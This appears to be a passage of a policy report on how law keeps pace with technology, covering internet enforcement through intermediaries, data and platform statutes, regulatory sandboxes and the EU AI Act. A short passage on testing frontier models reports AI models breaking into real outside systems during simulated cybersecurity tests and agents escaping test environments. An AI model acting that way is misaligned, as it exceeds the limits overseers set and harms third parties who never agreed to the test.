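The record on drafting mostly supports the first two predictions. The 180-day line and the 40-bit limit aged badly because the first depended on the price of storage and the second on the price of computing, and both prices fell exponentially. The takedown rules are a partial exception. Judges still use them even though they describe services in technical terms, but Napster got around them within a year. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the clearest case of a general rule that lasted but left the law uncertain, and people faced prison under a phrase whose meaning the courts had not settled.

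The third prediction, that late rules run into entrenched companies, is wrong about who resisted in the email case. Technology companies wanted the reform, and government agencies and their allies in the Senate opposed it. Section 230 suggests that early rules create entrenched interests too, since large companies grew up under its protection and now have much to lose from repeal. The encryption case supports the fifth prediction's warning more than its promise. American software firms were few and easy to find, but controlling them achieved less and less once users could get encryption elsewhere. Enforcement through platforms and payment firms has lasted longer.

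Scheduled review did better than waiting for agreement. The children's privacy act required the FTC to conduct one review of how it was working, within five years of the first rules taking effect. Only the ban on breaking digital locks required recurring reviews, and that process has been fussy and sometimes wrong. But when the Librarian of Congress got the exemption for mobile phones wrong, Congress corrected the mistake within two years.

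## Enforcing law on the internet through intermediaries, 2000 to 2026

The export controls on encryption failed because users could get the same protection without going through an American company. Governments have done much better online where people must go through an intermediary, a company such as an access provider, platform, payment firm or app store. The method has changed little since 2000. A court or legislature picks an intermediary with money or staff inside its territory, makes it liable for what its users do, and leaves its engineers to work out how to comply. Officials don't have to keep up with the technology, because the company already employs people who do. The drawback is that the company will usually comply in whatever way is cheapest for it.

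### Yahoo in Paris

In 2000 users of Yahoo's American auction site were selling Nazi memorabilia, which it was illegal to offer for sale in France. A French anti-racism group and a French Jewish students' group sued Yahoo in April. Yahoo argued, much as Johnson and Post had, that a website is equally available everywhere, so it could obey French law only by removing the items worldwide. The judge asked three experts, who estimated that Yahoo could recognise about 70% of French visitors from their internet addresses, and close to 90% if it also asked people to declare their nationality. Yahoo was already showing French-language advertisements to visitors from France.

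That November the judge ordered Yahoo to "take all necessary measures" to keep French users away from the auctions, with a penalty of 100,000 francs (about $13,000) for each day of delay after three months. In January 2001 Yahoo banned Nazi items from its auctions everywhere. It denied that the order was the reason, but it had assets in France that the court could seize. An American judge later ruled that the First Amendment barred enforcement of the order in the United States, but Yahoo kept the ban. Americans therefore lost access to auctions that were legal in their own country, although the Paris court had not asked for that. The ban came about nine months after the lawsuit began, and no legislature had to act.

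Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, another American legal scholar, opened *Who Controls the Internet* (2006) with this case. They argued that the internet had changed "from a technology that resists territorial law to one that facilitates its enforcement". They attributed this to physical coercion, which Barlow had thought useless online. A company with offices, bank accounts or employees in a country has something to lose there, and few companies can do without such ties. The founders of a "data haven" on Sealand, an abandoned tower in the North Sea, found that hardly anyone would do business with them. The technology had also changed, and by 2006 commercial services could identify a user's country with up to 99% accuracy. Advertisers wanted this for local promotions and card companies wanted it for catching fraud, so Yahoo lost its technical excuse without any government paying for the work.

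Kerr (2007) pointed out in a review, *Enforcing Law Online*, that the book's examples are favourable ones, and listed nine others in which the law had failed. Federal prosecutors charged only 94 people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2004, for instance, and about two-thirds of all email was spam. The man who wrote the "Love Bug" virus of May 2000, which did billions of dollars of damage, escaped prosecution because the Philippines had no law against what he had done. The country passed one about six weeks after the virus appeared, too late to use against him.

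Kerr proposed four factors to explain the difference, and the speed of legislation is not one of them. First, businesses are easier to regulate than individuals, and ordinary users are easier to regulate than determined offenders. Second, some laws work with modest compliance, while others, such as Chinese censorship, need nearly everyone to obey. Third, enforcement measures have to be affordable and politically acceptable. Fourth, either side may gain a temporary technical advantage, so any verdict on a law's success is provisional.

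### Cutting off payments to gambling sites

Online gambling was one of Kerr's examples of failure. About 2,000 sites were taking some $6 billion a year from Americans, although by his account every state prohibited it. Most of the operators were abroad, and prosecutors were not going to charge millions of gamblers. But nearly all the money passed through a bank or card company. In 2002 New York's attorney general used this to get Citibank to agree to block its cardholders' gambling payments. Congress extended the approach nationwide in October 2006 with the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which forbids gambling businesses to accept payments for illegal bets and requires payment firms to have procedures for blocking them.

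PartyGaming, a large online poker company listed in London, lost more than half its stock market value in a day and stopped taking American players once the president signed the act. Its privately owned rivals PokerStars and Full Tilt stayed. In 2011 prosecutors charged their founders with disguising gambling payments as purchases of goods such as jewellery and golf balls, and both sites stopped taking Americans' bets. PartyGaming had left the market long before the act's duties on payment firms took effect. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve took two years to write the detailed rules and then postponed them, so banks did not have to comply until June 2010, 44 months after the act became law.

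The act has needed little revision because it relies on other laws to define illegal gambling. After the Supreme Court struck down the federal restriction on sports betting in 2018, states legalised online betting, and the act no longer applied to those bets. The act's most awkward clause exempts fantasy sports, which in 2006 mostly meant season-long contests among friends. FanDuel and DraftKings later used the exemption to build a large business in daily contests for money. Offshore sites still take American bets, and some accept cryptocurrency, which can bypass banks. Rules on payment systems remain effective only as long as people need those systems to pay, which is the condition attached to the fifth prediction.

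### Napster, Grokster and BitTorrent

Programmers can also design systems that need no intermediary. Napster's servers indexed which users had which songs but did not store the music. The record companies that sued Napster in December 1999 therefore had a defendant that could stop the copying. A court ordered Napster to block copyrighted songs. By July 2001 the company reported that its filter was 99.4% effective, but the judge insisted on complete blocking, and the free service never reopened.

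Grokster's software had no central index because users' own computers kept the lists of files. The company therefore did not know what people were copying and could not stop them, and users could have kept copying without it. Lower courts accepted this as a defence. But in June 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously held that a company that offers a product in order to encourage illegal copying is liable for what its users then copy. Grokster had sought out Napster's former users and earned more from advertising the more its users copied. It closed that November. The rule applies however the software works, so a cleverer design could not have saved Grokster, but the ruling came 44 months after the record companies sued.

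By then many users had moved to BitTorrent, which the American programmer Bram Cohen released in 2001. The software splits a file into pieces, and everyone who is downloading the file passes on the pieces they already have. Cohen had not promoted piracy, and people also used the program to distribute large files lawfully. At first BitTorrent still relied on central targets, namely websites that listed the available files and servers, called trackers, that put users in touch with each other. Swedish police seized the servers of the best-known listing site, the Pirate Bay, in May 2006, but its operators had it running again within days. From 2005, newer versions of the software let users' computers find each other without a tracker. Film studios persuaded Cohen's company to remove pirated films from its search engine, which made little difference because people could use BitTorrent without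 the company. The lawsuits had closed one business after another but had also given programmers a reason to build systems that could run without a business, much as an open-weight AI model can run without its developer.

Copyright owners then took legal action against about 35,000 individual users in America between 2003 and 2008, and also pursued the companies that connected users to the internet. In 2018 Sony and other record labels sued Cox, an access provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew to be repeat infringers, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. The Supreme Court reversed the verdict in March 2026. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) explains that knowing about infringement is not enough to make a provider liable. The provider must have intended its service to be used for infringement, either by encouraging infringement or by tailoring the service to it. British courts,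 by contrast, have been ordering access providers to block the Pirate Bay since 2012.

Reed (2022), in *Cyberspace Institutions, Community and Legitimate Authority*, counts online copyright as a failure of state law, along with online privacy and defamation. Reed argues that copyright rules grew out of bargains between businesses, so ordinary users never accepted that the rules bound them. If the aim was to make people stop copying, that verdict is fair. Kerr set a lower standard, that creators could still sell enough to have a reason to create. American recorded-music revenue fell by about half between 1999 and 2014, then passed its old peak in 2021 (before adjusting for inflation), after people started paying for streaming. Lawsuits probably helped by keeping piracy inconvenient, but the industry recovered mainly because licensed services became easier to use than illegal ones.

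### How long three larger laws took

Yahoo and Grokster were court cases under existing law. New statutes for the internet have taken very different lengths of time.

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | Applied to platforms or firms | Proposal to adoption | Adoption to application | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | January 2012 | April 2016 | May 2018 | 51 months | 25 months | 76 months |
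| EU Digital Services Act | December 2020 | October 2022 | February 2024 | 22 months | 16 months | 38 months |
| US Take It Down Act | June 2024 | May 2025 | May 2026 | 11 months | 12 months | 23 months |

The data protection regulation covers almost every organisation that handles personal data, from hospitals to advertisers, and members of the European Parliament tabled nearly 4,000 amendments to it. A 1995 directive remained in force until the regulation replaced it. In 2014 the EU's highest court applied that directive to Google, which was founded three years after the directive was adopted, and ruled that people could ask the company to remove certain search results about themselves. Reed cites Google's process for handling these requests as an example of authority that does not rely on states, but Google created the process in response to the ruling.

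The new regulation has also worked on technology its drafters did not foresee. Italy's privacy regulator used it to halt ChatGPT in the country in March 2023, four months after its release. OpenAI restored the service within about a month, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. Enforcement against the biggest companies has been much slower. On the day the regulation took effect, campaigners complained about Facebook's legal basis for personalised advertising. The Irish regulator, which handled the case because Facebook's European headquarters are in Dublin, announced a fine 55 months later, which was longer than the EU had taken to pass the law.

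The Digital Services Act makes platforms act on notices of illegal content and explain their removals to users. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. The act took 38 months, close to the 36 in the standard illustration of the pacing problem, and the largest platforms had to comply six months before the rest. The drafters had less to settle than in 2012 because they kept the existing rule that a host is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about. They also gave the Commission direct supervision of the largest platforms, partly to avoid another bottleneck in Dublin. Even so, the Commission did not impose a fine in its first case, against the social network X, until December 2025, two years after opening it.

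The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent. It covers AI-made images as well as real ones, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026). Platforms must remove an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the penalty at $53,088 per violation. The Senate passed a first version in December 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Sponsors reintroduced the bill in January 2025, the House passed it 409 to 2, and the president signed it four months after its reintroduction.

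The act passed quickly because it contained little that anyone powerful opposed. Large platforms already ran takedown systems for copyright, and Meta, Google and Snap supported the bill, as did the First Lady, Melania Trump. The FTC could enforce the platform duties under its existing powers without first writing detailed rules. The act also gives victims no right to sue platforms and has no clause overriding state law, two questions on which Congress has repeatedly deadlocked. Civil liberties groups warned that the 48-hour deadline is too short to check whether a request is genuine, and that the act lacks the counter-notice process in the 1998 copyright law. Congress changed neither. By September 2026 the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was directing victims to a website where they could report platforms that miss the deadline.

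The act looks much slower when measured from the arrival of the technology. Reddit users were sharing AI-made pornographic videos of celebrities by late 2017, more than eight years before platforms had a federal duty to remove them. The wait was longer for real images, since a member of Congress had proposed in 2016 to make publishing them a federal crime. Most of the delay came before Congress took up the act, which passed in less than a year.

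### The objection that "lag" hides a choice

Some legal scholars conclude that the pacing problem misdescribes how law responds to technology. Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law*, disputes the usual story, in which a technology arrives, existing law fails and legislators catch up. Jones argues that if the technology itself forced the change, the same sequence would follow wherever it arrived, and it doesn't. The United States granted a patent on a mouse that scientists had engineered to develop cancer, while Canada's Supreme Court refused one under a law with almost identical wording.

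American judges also choose when to treat a technology as new, as two Supreme Court rulings from the same day in June 2014 illustrate. In *Riley v. California*, the Court ruled that police need a warrant to search an arrested person's mobile phone, though not their pockets, because a phone holds so much of a person's life. In the other case, the company Aereo had rented each customer a tiny separate antenna for watching broadcast television online, a design meant to avoid copyright fees. The Court ruled against Aereo because it saw the company as much like a traditional cable company, although an engineer might well have called Aereo's system more novel than a mobile phone.

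Privacy law tests Jones's argument on a larger scale. The FTC asked Congress for a general online privacy law in May 2000. The EU has since proposed, adopted and applied its regulation, while Congress still has not passed a law, although Americans and Europeans use much the same websites and phones. A House committee approved a bill by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, but it never reached the floor. According to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation ban left out of Trump agenda law*, the obstacles were disputes over whether individuals could sue and whether the federal law would override state ones. Neither dispute has much to do with the speed of technology. Goldsmith, who had earlier stressed how well governments could control the internet, wrote in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the lightly regulated American internet was threatening the country's basic institutions.

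Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, agree with Bennett Moses that existing law covers most new technologies, and treat real lags as the exception. They also ask which institution should decide whether an old rule still serves its purpose. A court can rule that a speed limit applies to self-driving cars, for example. The limit may now be pointless if it was meant to allow for slow human reactions, but it still makes sense if it was meant to save fuel. Choosing between those purposes may be a job for a legislature or an expert agency. Crootof and Ard also argue that leaving the law alone has consequences. If officials permit a technology by default, the people it harms have to organise for a new rule, whereas if officials restrict it, the people who profit from it have to organise, and they are usually fewer and better funded.

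Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws a more conservative conclusion and would mostly leave new technology to broad common-law duties, such as those against negligence and fraud. Judges can apply these duties to known facts, whereas legislators have to guess. Dickinson's example of hasty legislation is California's 2018 privacy act, which legislators rushed through to head off a stricter ballot measure. Industry lobbyists had helped to soften its wording, and large companies could absorb the compliance costs more easily than small ones.

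Dickinson explains well why detailed statutes age badly, but underestimates how long broad standards can leave people guessing. From 1995, Montana required daytime drivers only to go at a reasonable speed, and in 1998 its supreme court struck down the rule as too vague. Cox waited more than seven and a half years for a final answer under the judge-made standard for helping someone else infringe copyright. Dickinson also presents the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a warning against statutes written for a particular technology, but much of the trouble with that act came from the broad, undefined concept of authorisation. Nor could courts simply apply the common law to platforms that hosted intimate images, because Section 230 blocked most such claims.

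Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, start from the same fact as Dickinson, that old laws govern new technology, and see it as a failure of Congress. They define "regulatory debt" as what builds up when a government relies on laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing suitable ones. The term adapts "technical debt", which programmers use for shortcuts that make later changes to software harder. They argue that rules for frontier AI companies will be incomplete because Congress never regulated the markets in data, cloud computing, search and app stores on which those companies depend. They want a new expert agency as well as new rules. However, old laws become a burden because their premises fail, not because of their age. The debt metaphor therefore fits the 180-day email rule, whose reform failed in the Senate,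 but fits the French case badly, since an old law dealt with Yahoo well.

These critics are right that procedure explains only part of the delay, and that calling it all "lag" makes a decision look like an accident. But even when legislators choose the delay, people have to manage without a law. In 2019, for example, victims, schools, companies and state legislatures had no federal rule requiring websites to remove fake pornographic videos of real people. The cause of the delay does affect how they should plan. Faster procedures would help if procedure were the main obstacle, but not if the leaders of one chamber will not bring a bill to a vote. Political delay is also much harder to predict. Congress can pass a law in four months, but it has still not passed the privacy law that the FTC requested 26 years ago, so nobody waiting for federal legislation can count on a gap of about three years.

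## Regulatory sandboxes, 2016 to 2026

A regulatory sandbox lets selected firms test a product on real users for a limited time, under supervision and with some rules relaxed. Supporters say it can narrow the gap between law and technology without waiting for a legislature. Firms get to market sooner because they can serve their first customers before satisfying every rule. Regulators see the technology early and can write better rules while the product is still easy to change, which would ease the Collingridge dilemma. After ten years, there is good evidence that sandboxes help firms but very little evidence that they improve rules.

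### The Financial Conduct Authority's scheme

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, proposed its sandbox in November 2015 and opened it to applicants in June 2016. Most financial businesses in Britain need the FCA's authorisation to operate, and the FCA used its existing powers, without needing a new statute, to authorise start-ups for a limited business. The seven months from proposal to opening fit the fourth prediction, that agencies act sooner than legislatures.

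The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) explains how the scheme worked. Firms applied to join one of two six-month test periods a year. An applicant had to be doing or supporting financial business in the UK, and its product had to be genuinely innovative and have an identifiable benefit for consumers. The firm also had to show that it needed the sandbox and was ready to test. Each successful applicant got a case officer, who helped design the test.

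The FCA had four legal tools for these tests. It mostly used restricted authorisation, which let a firm do regulated business only up to the volume in its testing plan. It could also give a firm individual guidance on how a rule applied, promise in a letter not to take enforcement action, or waive one of its own rules, though not an act of Parliament.

Case officers added safeguards to suit each product. Firms that used digital currencies to send money abroad often had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. One company promised customers an interest-free loan of 95% of their home's value if it didn't sell the home within 90 days, and the FCA made it hold extra capital in case the sales fell through. Another firm sent customers automated financial advice but told them not to act on it until a second message confirmed that a human adviser had checked it. Every firm needed a plan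 for ending its test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. Each firm filed a final report after its test, and most of those with restricted authorisation later got full authorisation.

It was much less clear how a firm's final report could lead to changes in the permanent rules. The FCA said it shared what it learned across the organisation to inform supervision and policymaking. But it described no procedure for changing a rule that a test had shown to be unnecessary or too weak, and its review of the first year named no rule that the FCA had changed.

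The FCA received 146 applications for the first two cohorts and accepted 50 firms, of which 41 tested a product. Three-quarters of the first cohort completed their tests. Of those firms, around 90% were moving towards a wider launch, and at least 40% had received investment during or after the test. About a third of the firms that tested changed their business model significantly before launching. One firm used its exit plan because too few customers signed up. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of the firms would have launched anyway.

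The FCA had less to report on consumer protection. It claimed success because every test had followed its standard safeguards and it had devised special ones for particular firms, but it gave no figures for customers' losses or complaints. It was more candid about the limits of testing. Some firms could not get a bank account, and start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance often could not meet the conditions for authorisation, even for a small trial.

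The scheme has stayed small, with 172 of 629 applications accepted by the end of 2023, according to the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*. The FCA stopped admitting firms in cohorts in 2021 and now takes applications all year, as the ScaleUp Institute's *Scaleup programmes* notes.

### What the funding studies measured

The best-known study of the British scheme is *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), which began as a 2020 working paper from the Bank for International Settlements. It found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. Sandbox firms were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

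The study used data on the capital that British financial technology (fintech) firms raised between 2014 and 2019, both for firms that entered the sandbox and for a large group of similar firms that did not. Because the FCA admitted firms in successive cohorts, the economists could measure how each firm's fundraising changed after it entered and compare that with the change at firms outside the sandbox over the same period. A general boom in fintech investment would have increased fundraising in both groups, so it could not by itself explain the difference between them.

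The study attributes the effect to better information for investors and lower regulatory costs for firms. The effect was larger for small and young firms, about which investors know least. More of the money came from first-time and foreign investors, and firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less. But the American law professor Hilary Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, points out that the study does not rule out a simpler explanation, that investors treated admission as a stamp of approval. The FCA also chose firms partly because they were ready to test, and such firms may have been about to raise money anyway. Comparing them with similar firms reduces that problem but does not remove it.

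Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, also found evidence that the sandbox benefited firms that did not take part. This partly answers the worry that the FCA merely moved investment towards the firms it had picked.

All of these results measure money and business activity, not whether customers were safer or whether the FCA wrote better rules. A firm can raise more capital while selling a harmful product. Cornelli and colleagues caution that their findings do not necessarily mean sandboxes are good for society as a whole. Governments have been less careful. The UK government wants powers to set up sandboxes across the economy, and Privacy Laws & Business' *New regulatory sandbox powers* quotes its argument that the FCA's innovation services "helped firms launch faster and raise more capital".

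### Did regulators learn anything?

The most direct evidence on this comes from Canada, and it is discouraging. The law professor Doug Sarro studied how provincial securities regulators used sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms. Allen reports that the regulators kept supervising these platforms with sandbox tools long after the platforms had nominally left, so the temporary exception had in effect become permanent. Early contact with the firms also did little to help regulators anticipate risks. They tended to act on a risk only when it resembled one they knew from ordinary securities trading, or after customers had suffered enough harm to draw public attention. This is one study, and crypto is a hard case, but it tests the claim that matters most for the pacing problem, that a regulator involved in the test will anticipate problems.

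Regulators may also be able to learn without a live test. A 2019 report for the UN Secretary-General's special advocate on financial inclusion, also cited by Allen, found that regulators could have resolved most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without running the tests. An office that answers firms' questions often got similar results for less money. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the staff and money a sandbox would need.

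In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reviewed its sandbox schemes in 2022 and concluded they had been ineffective. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *How Regulatory Sandbox Programs Can Promote Technological Innovation and Consumer Welfare*, which favours sandboxes, attributes the schemes' uncertain future to a change in the bureau's regulatory approach. The bureau had a new director by then, so its conclusion may reflect politics as well as the schemes' results.

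Attempts to test across borders have done worse. In 2020, a network of financial regulators invited firms to run trials in several countries at once. Of 38 applicants, nine passed the assessments and two reached live testing. Allen notes that the network has not run a second round.

### Weaker protection and rival regulators

Allen has criticised sandboxes since 2019. The central objection is that they suspend rules that protect the public, while the benefits go mainly to the firms. A regulator that has chosen a firm and helped to design its test has a stake in the firm's success. It may come to see the market as the firm does, and may hesitate to tell other regulators what went wrong. Even a vigilant regulator gets a distorted sample of firms, because those that already comply with the law, or think it does not cover them, have no reason to apply.

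Allen argues that competition between regulators makes this worse. A country or state that opens a sandbox signals that it is friendly to new business. As others open their own, the signal loses its value, and each government has a reason to offer looser terms than its neighbours. Sarro found some of this in Canada, where regulators had the power to stop the crypto platforms but might have looked hostile to innovation if they had used it.

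Brian Knight of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, has given the fullest replies. Knight (2022) told Maryland legislators that sandboxes carry risks for consumers and competition, but that good design can reduce them. Knight and Mitchell (2023) also acknowledge the fear that firms with less liability will take more risks at their customers' expense. The obvious remedy is to relax licensing and paperwork but leave firms liable for any harm they cause. The British scheme partly supports Knight's argument, since the FCA mostly used restricted authorisations and often added safeguards not required of ordinary firms. Allen's objection is stronger against schemes that waive consumer protection law itself.

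In *Sandbox Boundaries*, Allen (2019) accepted that a loss of protection might be justifiable if regulators learned enough about the technology to do their jobs better. The two sides therefore disagree largely about whether regulators do learn that much, which the funding studies don't measure.

In a 2025 article, Allen extends the criticism to AI and doubts that generative AI is useful enough to justify relaxing any rules, citing a model that could not count the letters in "strawberry". That argument dated quickly, since within a year a leading model could manage software tasks that take a skilled person about five hours. Allen's argument that sandboxes are a poor fit for AI has held up better. They make most sense in closed industries where little is changing, as the legal scholars Cristie Ford and Quinn Ashkenazy have argued, and AI companies already have plenty of money and reasons to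 innovate.

### European sandboxes for AI

Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, either its own or one shared with other states. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act, moved it to 2 August 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the amendment's publication date as 24 July 2026. The amendment came into force three days later, less than a week before the old deadline.

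The Commission proposed rules for AI sandboxes in April 2021, so the new deadline falls 76 months after the proposal. The EU's data protection regulation also took 76 months from proposal to application. In 2023 the law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe recommended sandboxes because they could respond to new technology faster than the AI Act, which he thought was already partly outdated. Countries were free to open sandboxes early, but those that waited for the deadline will open them after several of the Act's duties have taken effect.

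The European sandbox relaxes the rules less than its name suggests. A company agrees a plan with the national authority and develops or tests its system under supervision, sometimes on real people. The company stays liable for any damage it causes, but the authority will not fine it for breaking the AI Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. At the end, the company receives a report it can use to show that its system complies. Allen's complaint about suspended protections therefore applies less to the European sandbox than to some American schemes.

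The amendment also allows the EU's AI Office to run its own sandbox. It would cover certain AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both, which could include products from frontier developers. But small and medium-sized firms get priority, and the office may decide not to open one.

Spain started early, announcing a pilot with the Commission in June 2022. It adopted the rules for the pilot in November 2023 and chose 12 high-risk AI systems in April 2025, in fields such as employment, biometrics and essential services. Participants practised complying with the AI Act's requirements for such systems, which did not yet apply, so Spain had no AI Act rule to waive. The Spanish AI agency used their experience to write 16 guides, which it published in December 2025. This is a clearer route from test to guidance than the FCA described. However,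 the guides are not binding, and the pilot did not measure whether the systems became safer. The EU has since postponed the duties the guides explain until December 2027 at the earliest.

### American and British schemes for AI

Utah has gone furthest in letting companies test AI on the public. A state law that took effect in May 2024 created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree to reduce penalties or relax state rules for a company for 12 months, renewable once for another 12. Its first agreement was with ElizaChat, a company developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers. In January 2026 the state agreed to let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew routine prescriptions without a doctor's approval each time. Doctors first had to review 250 renewals in each class of medicine.

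In March 2025 Utah enacted a law on mental health chatbots, after the office studied the subject. Companies must tell users that the chatbot is not human and may not sell what users tell it about their health. The law came within a few months of the ElizaChat agreement, so it probably drew more on the office's consultations with therapists and companies than on trial results. That fits the UN report's finding that regulators can often learn by asking. Nobody has published a controlled study of the Utah scheme, or of any other AI sandbox, comparable to the work on British fintech.

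Texas opened its sandbox in January 2026 under a broader AI law. A company can test an AI system for up to 36 months without the state licence or authorisation it would otherwise need, and the attorney general cannot prosecute it for breaking a rule the state has waived. The law's own bans, such as its ban on systems built to encourage self-harm, still apply. Participants report every quarter on how the system performs and what users say about it. No test has had time to run its full term, so there are no final results yet.

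Senator Ted Cruz of Texas proposed a federal sandbox for AI, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025. The bill would let a company ask the White House science office to waive or modify federal rules that hinder its AI product. The agency responsible for each rule would have about three months to object, and the science office could overrule an objection. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. Each year the office would send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend based on results from the sandbox, and these proposals would have a fast route to a vote.

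Lessons from a test would have a more definite route into permanent law under the proposal than under the FCA's scheme, but they would mainly lead to fewer rules. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse for Unfettered Deregulation*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the proposal an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation. A ten-year waiver is also hard to call an experiment, and the Canadian platforms show how easily a shorter one can become the norm.

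Britain, which pioneered the sandbox, has moved slowly on AI. In October 2025 the government asked for views on an AI Growth Lab, which would let companies try AI products in live markets under temporarily changed rules. The FCA could run its sandbox because it wrote many of the rules it was waiving, but the Growth Lab would need to change laws made by Parliament. In a March 2026 debate, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes pointed out that this would take primary legislation and asked for a general AI bill instead (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In June a minister's written answer still described what the Lab "would" do (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

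The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), published in July, sets out how the new powers would work. Officials would identify a legal obstacle, and the government would legislate for a sandbox before businesses could apply. If the test went well, ministers would ask Parliament to make the change permanent. The scheme needs one act to create the powers, further legislation to open each sandbox and more to keep the result. In September, HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) still listed the powers among its plans. The Growth Lab had no participants or results nearly a year after the government announced it.

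### Testing a frontier model is different

The word "sandbox" has an older meaning in computing that is easy to confuse with the regulatory one. A technical sandbox is an isolated environment built to stop a program from reaching other systems. A regulatory sandbox relieves a company of some restrictions while real customers use its product. A company might use both, but a regulator's permission does not keep software contained.

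A regulatory sandbox works only if the regulator can confine the harm to a few people. The FCA could do this with volume limits and refunds because a bad payment app mostly hurts the people who signed up for it. A frontier model can hurt people unconnected with the test. In September 2026 Anthropic described how its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests meant to be simulations. A limit on customer numbers would not have protected the owners of those systems, who were not customers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) counts AI agents' escapes from test environments among the incidents that have damaged public trust, and lists containment controls among the gaps in British law. A company also cannot have a working exit plan for an open-weight model, because anyone may already have copied it.

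The test also has to resemble later use. A home-sale guarantee works much the same way for its thousandth customer as for its tenth, but what a general-purpose model does depends on what its users ask, and the people most likely to misuse it will not volunteer for a supervised trial. Developers also release better models while a test is running. METR found that the length of task leading models can manage has doubled every 131 days from 2023. At that rate, it grows about 2.6-fold during one of the FCA's six-month test periods, and Texas allows tests six times as long. By the end of a Texas test, the developer would almost certainly have replaced the model, so the state's evidence would be about a product that few people still used.

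Finally, the regulator must be able to judge the result. A qualified adviser can read automated financial advice and say whether it suits the customer, but no official can assess everything a frontier model might do, and the dangerous abilities are often the hardest to measure. The developer usually knows far more than the regulator. In Canada, regulators who had been working closely with firms still mostly recognised risks they already knew.

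Sandboxes work by relaxing rules, which limits their use for frontier AI in the United States. The FCA's scheme was valuable to start-ups because they could not legally serve customers without authorisation. American frontier developers need no general licence to release a model, so they can already test on millions of people, and a sandbox would offer them relief only from other laws.

Sandboxes are much better suited to testing particular uses of AI than to testing the underlying models. In a trial of prescription renewals, a state can limit the medicines, doctors can check the AI's decisions, and the patients are much like those who would use the service later. Utah could learn from such a trial whether AI renews prescriptions safely. But it would learn very little about what else the underlying model can do, and it might have to repeat the trial when the company switched to a new model.

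## The EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

The EU's AI Act also began as a law about particular uses of AI. The European Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as governments scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It required makers of "high-risk" systems, for instance in hiring, credit scoring and policing, to manage the risks, check their data and assess compliance before selling the system. Makers of chatbots only had to ensure that people knew they were talking to a machine, and makers of most other software had no new duties.

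General-purpose models do not fit this scheme, because their makers cannot say in advance what they are for. One model can screen job applicants, plan a holiday or write malware, depending on what its user asks. The proposal had no category for such models, although OpenAI had been selling access to an early one, GPT-3, since 2020. In Bennett Moses's terms, the proposal rested on a premise that was about to become false. The Act tests the first prediction, that rules naming a technology age fast, more directly than any internet statute does, because the technology changed while legislators were still writing the law.

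### From uses to models

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 months after the proposal. The usual account, repeated in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026), is mostly right that ChatGPT's success led EU policymakers to cover the underlying models as well, but the member states' governments had noticed the gap earlier. A Slovenian draft of November 2021 mentioned general-purpose systems mainly to exempt them, and a French draft of May 2022 imposed duties on their makers. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, the governments agreed a common position that extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems and left the Commission to work out the details.

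After ChatGPT's release, this drafting problem became the main dispute. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 contained separate duties for "foundation models". In November, near the end of negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for models and proposed codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023) says the missing category troubled the final weeks of talks. AI companies also lobbied to keep models out of the law entirely. The third prediction, that late rules meet entrenched interests, fits this episode only loosely, because France and Germany wanted to protect two start-ups, the seven-month-old Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which they hoped would catch up with the American companies.

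Negotiators reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023 that kept binding duties for model providers. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document how it built the model, tell companies that build on it what it can do, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by simulating attacks, assess and reduce risks to society at large, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

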